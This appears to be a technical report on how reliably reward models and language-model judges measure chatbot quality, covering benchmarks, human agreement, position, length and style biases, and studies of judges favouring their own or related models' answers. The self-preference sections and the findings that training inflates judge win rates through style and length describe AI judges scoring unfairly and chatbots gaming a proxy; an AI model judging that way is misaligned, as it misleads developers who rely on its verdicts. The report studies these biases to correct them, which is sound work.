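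With only nine reward models, the evidence for either correlation is weak. A correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before naming the best. They also chose the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, which narrows the range of scores and makes any correlation less stable. As they acknowledge, the result applies only to one small chatbot and one training method. It is good reason to distrust small differences at the top of RewardBench, but it does not show that a high score does harm.

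### RewardBench 2 and other successors

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users, which reward models are less likely to have seen already. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the 2025 paper scored 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on prompts with exact constraints, such as avoiding the letter "u".

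One category covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well here if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and keeps the gap between right and wrong larger than the spread among the right answers. A judge that scored "red" much higher than "green" would give one chatbot a win where people would call a tie.

The researchers ran two experiments to check whether the benchmark predicts results in practice. In the first, a chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picked answers. In the second, they trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models, and the link was much weaker. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots, and some high scorers gave little or no improvement.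 The drop was largest when the reward model and the chatbot had started from different base models.

Thies and colleagues found on the same benchmark that reward models with higher scores tended to be better calibrated, but the relationship was imperfect, so a developer can't infer a model's calibration from its leaderboard score. The relationship was weakest for maths and exact constraints. They suggest that the model's confidence is a poor guide to correctness on these tasks because a small slip can make the whole answer wrong.

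Evidence is mixed on whether accuracy on pairs predicts chatbot quality. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in long conversations, cites RMB, a test of reward models in 49 real-world scenarios, where accuracy on pairs was only weakly related to the quality of the resulting chatbots. This appears to conflict with the 0.77 from Frick and colleagues. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) also notes doubts about whether accuracy on a fixed set of pairs carries over to new data.

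Most of these benchmarks test whether a reward model can find the better answer to a prompt, but few test whether it gives the right win rate between two chatbots, which is what measuring a gain requires. A reward model could pick the best of 16 answers from one chatbot every time and still score all of that chatbot's answers slightly too high relative to a rival's.

### Where the fit breaks

A reward model can overvalue a chatbot it has never seen. *CHARM* (2025) compared a reward model's win rates with those implied by human votes and found that the model overvalued some chatbots. *CHARM* then adjusted the model using Arena scores for just two chatbots. The adjusted model tracked human preferences better even on chatbots not used in the adjustment, which suggests that the bias came from features that many chatbots share.

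Reward models also have more trouble judging better chatbots. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs where both answers had high scores, their reward models' accuracy fell. They gave three possible reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. As a chatbot improves through training, more of its answers fall into this high-scoring range. If its developers trained it against the same reward model, the scores can also rise well beyond the range anyone has checked.

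Reward models can make confident mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of answer. In one of Anthropic's test examples, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing, and the other is fluent and detailed but subtly wrong. The reward models gave the wrong answer a much higher score. This may be because researchers wrote both answers by hand, while the training data contained only answers from models. It would be a serious flaw in a judge, because a chatbot that learned to admit ignorance would appear to have got worse.

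New prompts can cause the same trouble as new chatbots. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes it as unclear how well current reward models can judge long research reports. Before relying on a judge, a developer can test for this with the method in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), which changes the prompts, the answers or both, for instance by switching language, and measures accuracy and calibration error again. This needs new human labels wherever the change could alter which answer people prefer.

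A reward model depends on the people who label its training data as much as on the text they compare. At one stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied some 80% of the labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, so some of the disagreement was probably noise that fitting averaged out.

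Real differences in taste between groups of users do not average out. Suppose 70% of Arena's voters prefer a detailed answer to a short one, but only 40% of a company's customers do. A reward model that correctly predicts 70% for Arena is 30 percentage points too high for the company's customers, on the same prompt and answers. The company would need labels from its own customers to find the error, because the reward model's calibration curve on Arena votes would look perfect. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticises general benchmarks for overlooking preferences that depend on the user.

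## General language models prompted as judges

Fitting a reward model takes many thousands of human labels, ideally from the people who will use the chatbot. A developer without labels can write grading instructions for a general language model and start judging answers the same day. The verdicts depend on how the model was trained, how the instructions are worded, and features of the answers such as their order, length and layout.

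### The grading prompt

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) popularised the use of general language models as judges and published the prompts. The main prompt contains instructions to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore their order, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short comparison, then gives its verdict as a machine-readable code for A, B or a tie.

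The researchers also had the judge score single answers from 1 to 10, but warned that these scores can miss small differences and may shift if the developer changes the judge. For maths questions, a third prompt includes a correct answer for reference.

When the judge compared two answers directly, the researchers showed it the pair in both orders. An answer won only if the judge preferred it both times, and otherwise the result was a tie. Judging each pair once, in random order, is an alternative that takes half as many judgments.

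When judging conversations of more than one turn, GPT-4 also sometimes referred to the wrong assistant's earlier answer if the researchers put each turn in a separate prompt. Showing both full conversations in one prompt greatly reduced these mistakes.

### Agreement with people on MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six chatbots, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They defined agreement as the chance that two different judges, picked at random, give the same verdict on a random question. These are the results for the first turn:

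| Judges compared | Ties included | Decisive verdicts only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 scoring single answers, and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The paper's best-known claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time and as often as people agree with each other, comes from the right-hand column. That column leaves out every pair that either judge called a tie, including pairs where GPT-4's verdict changed after the swap, which counted as ties. This left 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person.

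Leaving out ties can make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one. On a sample of about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with people on 87% of decisive verdicts and Anthropic's early Claude-v1 on 84%. Including ties widened the gap, to 64% and 53%, because Claude-v1 gave far fewer decisive verdicts.

Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer comparing two versions of one chatbot should expect agreement near 70%.

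A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A. Two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore also measured how often one person agreed with the majority of voters, which was 90% on decisive verdicts and 81% with ties. These figures are probably too high as upper limits for a judge, since each person's own vote seems to count toward the majority. Even so, GPT-4's 66% with ties leaves considerable room for improvement.

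When someone disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake in their own judgment, but GPT-4 may also just have been persuasive.

Newer judges show no sign of a large improvement over GPT-4's result. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. Where people had a preference, the models agreed with it 79% to 85% of the time, though the counting rule differs slightly from the 2023 one. Noise in the human votes limits how high any judge can score.

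The same judges had kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues take the gap between agreement and kappa as evidence that plain agreement makes judges look better than they are. It does, but 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The lower kappas probably also reflect ties, which the agreement figures leave out.

### Position bias

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It chose the first answer and gave greater detail as the reason. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 chose the other one and gave the same reason.

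To measure this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which gave 80 pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 was also influenced by the label "Assistant A". When the researchers swapped the labels, the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer fell from 75% to 11%, and the share favouring the second rose from 0% to 29%.

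The cause is uncertain, but Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data or the way these models read text from left to right. Position mattered most when the judge had little else to distinguish the answers. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, which is closer to it in ability. GPT-4 was also more consistent on maths and coding (86% each) than on the humanities (36%).

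Suppose a judge picks a winner based on content in 60 of 100 pairs, with the candidate winning 36 of them, and picks whichever answer comes first in the other 40. If the candidate always comes first, it wins 76% of the time. If the order is random, it wins about 56%. If the developer runs every pair in both orders and counts a split verdict as a tie, the candidate gets 36 wins, 40 ties and 24 losses, which is a 56% win rate with ties counted as half wins and 60% with ties excluded. Randomizing and swapping both remove the unfair advantage, but neither can recover which answers the judge would have picked in the 40 pairs based on content.

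Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but did not noticeably improve its agreement with people.

Position bias on MT-Bench varies widely among newer judges, even expensive ones. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba.

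*Judging the Judges* tested five judges on pairs of identical answers and reached a more optimistic conclusion, calling position bias negligible in all five. The judges of 2023 also rated every identical pair a tie, but they showed position bias when the answers were merely similar.

A judge that shows little position bias on one task may show more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, it favoured the second answer in 794 of the 908 comparisons affected by order. Long answers can be a particular problem. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset when the answers were swapped.

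*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts come largely from close pairs, which often matter least for ranking chatbots. That is reassuring for someone ranking a wide range of chatbots, but less so for a developer measuring a small update.

### Length bias

A longer answer often contains more useful information, so a judge that scores depth and detail has some reason to favour it. Verbosity bias occurs when a judge gives credit for extra words that add nothing. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list and put the reworded copy before the original, so every item appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

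GPT-4 did well on this crude test, but length can still affect its judgments. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 turbo as both the judge and the baseline. GPT-4 turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3% when researchers asked it to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* offers a statistical remedy. It estimates how the judge would have voted if both answers had been the same length. For a candidate *m*, a baseline *b* and a prompt *x*, it models the log-odds that the judge prefers the candidate as

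(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term is the general difference between the two chatbots. In the second, *d* is how much longer the candidate's answer is, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to length for this pair of chatbots. The tanh function levels off, so extra length has less effect when the candidate's answer is already much longer. The third term allows for prompts that are harder for one chatbot than for the other.

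The analyst fits the model to the judge's verdicts, sets the length term to zero, converts the remaining log-odds to a probability for each prompt, and averages over all prompts. The result still has the properties of a win rate. A chatbot scores 50% against itself, and swapping the candidate and baseline turns a score of 40% into 60%.

Suppose the candidate's quality term is −0.4, φ is 1 and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we leave out the prompt term, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76, or 0.36, which gives the candidate a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the candidate is favored only because the judge prefers longer answers.

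Something similar happened on the real leaderboard in March 2024:

| Chatbot | Average length compared with baseline | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 32% shorter | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| A Mistral model tuned by Snorkel | 28% longer | 34.9% | 30.0% |

The Snorkel model led by 5.9 points before the adjustment and trailed by 10.4 points after it. The adjustment also made the range of win rates in the GPT-4 turbo experiment much narrower, from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones.

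Length control also brought the ranking closer to that of human voters. In the original paper, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though *RainbowPO* (2024) gives the starting value as 0.93. The original comparison covered 38 chatbots and had a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could plausibly be due to chance.

The adjusted figure estimates the result for a hypothetical case in which the answers are equally long. If users prefer a candidate's longer answers because they explain more, the correction removes part of a real gain. The correction also needs many verdicts and a careful fit, because developers can exploit it just as they can exploit a raw score.

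Telling the judge to ignore length seems to have little effect. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four open models judge 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. After allowing for other differences between the answers, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer ones, while people showed no significant preference on length. Adding an instruction against length bias left at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged.

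Other results for newer judges conflict on whether they favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* instead expanded 50 answers to nearly three times their length, on the assumption that a fair judge would call a tie. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points. The margin was 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter answer by 12 points.

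The controlled test is probably the better evidence. In ordinary answers, length varies with quality, so faults in the longer answers can hide a judge's preference for padding. Still, when *Judging the Judges* cut answers short to make them incomplete, all five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even judges that favoured padding could recognise missing content.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared how people and language-model judges rate verbosity. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,500 answers from 25 chatbots, and 151 people rated 300 of them. When ratings were averaged by chatbot, their correlation with word count was 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for people. This suggests that the judges relied more on length, while people may have been rating something else,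 such as needless preambles.

However, the human averages were noisy, with a reliability of only 0.31, where 1 means no noise. Correcting for that would raise the human correlation to about 0.79, so noise could explain most of the gap. These also weren't ratings of quality, and a judge can detect length accurately without scoring longer answers higher.

### Style bias

Formatting can sway a judge even when the content is the same. *Judging the Judges* paired plain prose with versions in markdown, a markup language for headings, bold text and lists. Two people who judged a small sample of 30 pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human figure.

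Signs of scholarship can have a similar effect. In Hou and colleagues' study, a one-standard-deviation increase in the diversity of an answer's citations raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four judges. Only the people could open the cited papers.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether style could account for the gains that developers report from preference training. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions where a version of GPT-4 compares each chatbot's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They changed the prompt so that the judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style as well as giving an overall verdict. Across the chatbots, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and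 0.11 with conciseness. The pattern was similar for four judges.

A near-perfect correlation doesn't prove that style caused the verdicts. The judge gave all the scores in one reading, so its overall preference may have influenced the style scores.

The next experiment changed the answers directly. The researchers took the answers of their top-scoring chatbot, made one kind of change to all of them, and measured how much its score fell:

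| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic tone | 96% |

The small penalty for factual errors is worrying, though the factual change affected only one claim, while the sarcastic rewrite affected the whole answer. Compressing an answer as much as possible can also remove useful content. The experiment shows that a judge can miss an important error in an otherwise good answer, but it doesn't establish how much weight judges generally give to tone relative to factual accuracy.

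Finally, Feuer and colleagues measured what preference training changed. They compared three chatbots, built by training Meta's Llama 3 8B on example answers from different datasets, with versions further trained with DPO on preference data. Besides the judge's win rate, they used 19 existing benchmarks with known correct answers, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 test items in total.

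| Starting dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

With Magpie, the win rate given by the judge more than doubled, while accuracy on world knowledge fell and accuracy on safety rose by 5 points. Percentage points of win rate and accuracy are not directly comparable, but the difference is still large when both are converted to odds. The odds of a win roughly tripled, while the odds of a correct safety result rose by about a fifth. The changes in instruction following were all within the margins of error.

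The judge may still have been right about which answers people would prefer. In the same paper, Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people also respond to style. Preference training aims to make answers more appealing and shouldn't be expected to teach many new facts. But the results undermine developers' common claim that a higher win rate means a chatbot has become more accurate or safer. Claims about accuracy and safety need tests with known answers. The study also used only small chatbots, one judge benchmark and one preference dataset.

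Analysts can control for style as they do for length, by adding features such as the number of lists or headings to the regression. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* suggests this extension but does not test it. A developer could also remove the formatting from both answers before judging, but this could hide useful formatting, such as a table or code block, from the judge.

### Errors of fact and reasoning

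A judge may also miss an error because one of the answers misleads it. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many integers solve the inequality |x + 5| < 10, it correctly said 19. But when it judged answers to the same question, it copied the faulty working in one of them and declared that answer, 20, correct.

GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases. Telling it to solve the question before judging reduced this to 6. Having it solve the question separately, without seeing the answers, and then adding its solution to the judging prompt reduced this to 3.

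Newer judges have improved most in this area. Norman and colleagues used JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons labeled for correctness instead of taste. GPT-4o, from 2024, picked the correct answer 66.7% of the time. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%. The improvement depended heavily on the model, and GPT-5.4-mini, also from 2026, scored only 69.6%.

A judge that matches people's preferences well may still be poor at spotting errors. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but ranked twentieth on JudgeBench. The right judge therefore depends on whether the prompts mostly have correct answers or are matters of taste.

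### How the wording of the prompt changes the result

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, tests how prompt wording affects GPT-4's judgments. The researchers compared DPO with PPO, an older method that trains a chatbot against a reward model, on summarising Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 as the judge, with two prompts. With the simple prompt, they asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important information. With the concise prompt, they also asked which was more concise, because GPT-4 had favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did.

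The researchers compared three systems against the same baseline, PPO at its best setting. The systems were a model trained only on human-written summaries, DPO, and PPO at a setting that made its output more random and worse.

| Judge | DPO | Human-written examples only | PPO, more random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |

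DPO narrowly lost to PPO under one GPT-4 prompt and narrowly won under the other. The DPO comparison had 272 human responses, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. At that sample size, the human figure is clearly different from 50%, but neither GPT-4 figure is. All the judges ranked the three systems in the same order, so a ranking alone would have hidden this disagreement. GPT-4's results with the concise prompt were closer to the human result on DPO, but still 11 points below it for the model trained on examples.

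The simple prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the concise prompt on individual DPO comparisons (70% against 67%). Its win rate was less accurate because its errors went against DPO more often. Choosing a prompt by agreement alone would have meant picking the one with the larger error in the measured gain.

The researchers used the concise prompt for their main summarisation results because its win rates were generally closer to people's. This is a sensible use of human labels, but developers who can choose among several prompts can also keep the one that favours their own method. The human study supports the choice here. Without such a study, a reader couldn't tell whether the chosen prompt was more accurate or just gave the developers better results.

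Better prompts can also improve judges' agreement with people. *Judging the Judges* tested a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, and ran it with each pair of answers in both orders. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, with ties counted as a possible verdict, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by less, and their gains could be due to chance. Part of the benefit may come from extra ties that match ties in the human labels.

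### Cost, repeatability and noise

One advantage of prompted judges over people is their lower cost. With the improved prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.001 per comparison and agreed with people 71.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $0.015 and agreed 69.5% of the time. The difference in agreement is well within the margin of error, so the cheaper judge was at least a reasonable choice for this task.

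Prompted judges are also easy to rerun. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues, judges repeat their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. Repeatable judges can still be biased. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both highly repeatable, yet they had the two largest position biases. Companies also update and retire their models, and Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that future versions of GPT-4 might not reproduce their examples.

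A single verdict from a good model judge can be less noisy than a single human vote, though the evidence is indirect. In the summarisation study, two people agreed on 65% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO, while GPT-4 agreed with a person on 67% or 70%, depending on the prompt. On MT-Bench's first-turn questions, GPT-4 also agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other. A person may be tired or distracted, or may have unusual taste, and a language model's training on text from many people may average out some of these effects.

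The bias remains, however. The simple prompt, for example, underestimated DPO's win rate by 11 points. Whether a fixed budget is better spent on human votes or automatic verdicts depends on the size of the bias. At $1 per human vote and $0.01 per automatic verdict, $100 buys either 100 votes or 10,000 verdicts. The margin of error would be about 10 points for the votes and about 1 point for the verdicts, but the verdicts would also include the judge's bias. The verdicts will usually give the better estimate if that bias is 2 points, and the votes usually will if it is 11. The developer cannot tell how large the bias is from the verdicts alone, and it may be larger when the judge is grading its own answers or those of a related model.

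## Judges related to the chatbot they grade

A chatbot can be related to its judge in three ways:

- The judge wrote the answers itself. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants.
- The judge and the chatbot share a maker or lineage, as when GPT-4 graded ChatGPT for Meta. This can lead to family preference.
- The chatbot learned from the judge's output, such as example answers that the judge wrote or pairs of answers that it labelled. Researchers call the advantage this gives the chatbot *preference leakage*.

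The judge may be related to the baseline instead of the candidate. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 turbo is both judge and baseline, so any self-preference would lower the other chatbots' win rates.

### Why a judge's votes for itself prove little

Measuring self-preference requires comparing how often a judge picks its own answer with how often that answer is better, based on evidence other than the judge's verdict. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 90% of comparisons with a weaker model. That would be a large bias if its answers were better in only 60% of them, but no bias if they were better in 90%.

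*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three models unrelated to the judge as its "gold" judgment. The three models may share the judge's tastes, and the gold judgments would then count those tastes as quality.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check answers by running the code or comparing them with a key. A judge's vote for its own answer is deserved if that answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful if the reverse is true. Part of the apparent self-preference did come from better answers. The method can't be used directly on open-ended requests, such as writing a wedding toast, which are the main reason for having a judge.

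Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the problem as a formula. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Let *d* be how often it votes for itself in those pairs, and *h* how often it does so in the others. Its votes for itself then exceed the share it deserves by

(1 − a) · h − a · (1 − d).

If *a* is 60%, *d* is 90% and *h* is 40%, the judge votes for itself 70% of the time, 10 points more than it should. The 10 extra points are 16 points of undeserved votes minus 6 points of deserved votes that it failed to give. The harmful part depends on *h*, so most later work concentrates on cases where the judge's own answer is worse.

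### Wrong answers to hard questions

A judge that tossed a coin would vote for its own wrong answers half the time, which could be mistaken for strong self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues argue that poor judging can be mistaken for self-preference in real measurements too. Harmful self-preference is measured only on questions that the judge itself answered badly, so it is probably also poor at judging other answers to them.

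The control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the opposing answer the same. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time and for the substitute 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

The researchers reran four earlier experiments with this control, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. About half of the findings (51%) stayed statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. These are some of the results:

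| Judge | Test | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths (MATH-500) | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Maths (MATH-500) | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General requests (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | General requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

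The GPT-4 result revises one of the best-known findings in this area, reported by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in 2024, that language models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them. In the rerun, GPT-5 decided which summary was better, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for the worse summary less often when it was their own than when it was another model's. The GPT-4 figure comes from only 59 summaries, but a second news dataset gave a similar result.

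Self-preference remained in some of the larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the excess for Qwen 2.5 judges grew steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion one, though the last figure is based on 50 questions. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the pattern is a concern because developers usually choose strong models as judges.

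The percentages apply only to pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse, so the effect on its overall win rate is smaller. If its answer is worse in 20% of pairs, an excess of 19.3 points adds about 4 points to its win rate.

The control may also remove family preference along with the noise. The study included several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so some of the substitute answers could come from the judge's close relatives. If the judge favours those too, the control subtracts its votes for them as if they were noise. For open-ended tasks, it is also unclear whether the two "worse" answers are equally bad. To address this, the researchers report that judges and their substitutes had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85.

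### Answers of nearly equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good, so an unbiased judge should pick its own about half the time. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models, most of them newer than those above. Each model answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25.

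Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often the model picked its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, how often the same judge picked a designated answer both times when other models had written the whole pair.

| Judge | Picked its own answer both times | Baseline | Difference |
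|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. So a judge that grades its own answers may well understate their quality.

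These differences convert into win rates if the judge's verdicts are equally stable in both kinds of pair and a verdict that changes with the order of the answers counts as a tie worth half a win. The difference is then how far the judge's own win rate is from 50%. Against equally good answers, LongCat would give itself a win rate of about 81%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would give itself about 27%.

Yang and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, though they say it removes these too. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so a preference for length raises the count when the longer answer is designated and lowers it when the shorter one is. The baseline therefore comes to about half of the judge's stable verdicts, whatever the judge's preferences. A judge that both prefers and writes long answers would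 still appear to favour itself. This may not matter much to a developer who wants to know how far off a win rate is, but it weakens the evidence that the judge responds to its own authorship.

The method also depends on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those two models slightly overrate Claude's answers, then many of the "equal" pairs contain a worse answer from Claude, and a fair judge would pick the other one. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, concentrating on close cases, and their groups matched the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time. That agreement is decent for hard cases, but it doesn't rule out a small, consistent error in the scores for one model.

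### The same candidate under different judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studies family preference without deciding which answers are better. It compares different judges' verdicts on the same candidate. If Qwen's answers do better under a Qwen judge than under the other judges, their quality can't be the reason, because the answers are the same.

The study used four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge graded its own answers. If a verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted it as half a win for each side.

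The simple measure of family preference is the win rate a judge gives its own family minus the average win rate it gives other families. The corrected measure instead subtracts the average win rate that the other three judges give the first judge's family.

| Family | Win rate under its own judge | Average under the other three judges | Simple measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
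| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

Across the four families, the simple measure correlated at 0.95 with answer quality, so it mostly measured which family was best. Qwen looks heavily biased on this measure, but its answers were the strongest, and the other judges preferred them too. Yi's answers were the weakest, so its judge could favour them considerably and still look neutral, with a win rate just under 50%.

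The algebra shows why. Write the win rate that judge *j* gives family *c* as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc,

where b_c is the family's general strength and γ_jc is the extra support from that particular judge. For a family *f* and its own judge, the simple measure works out at 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff) and the corrected one at 4/3 × γ_ff. The strength term drops out of the corrected measure.

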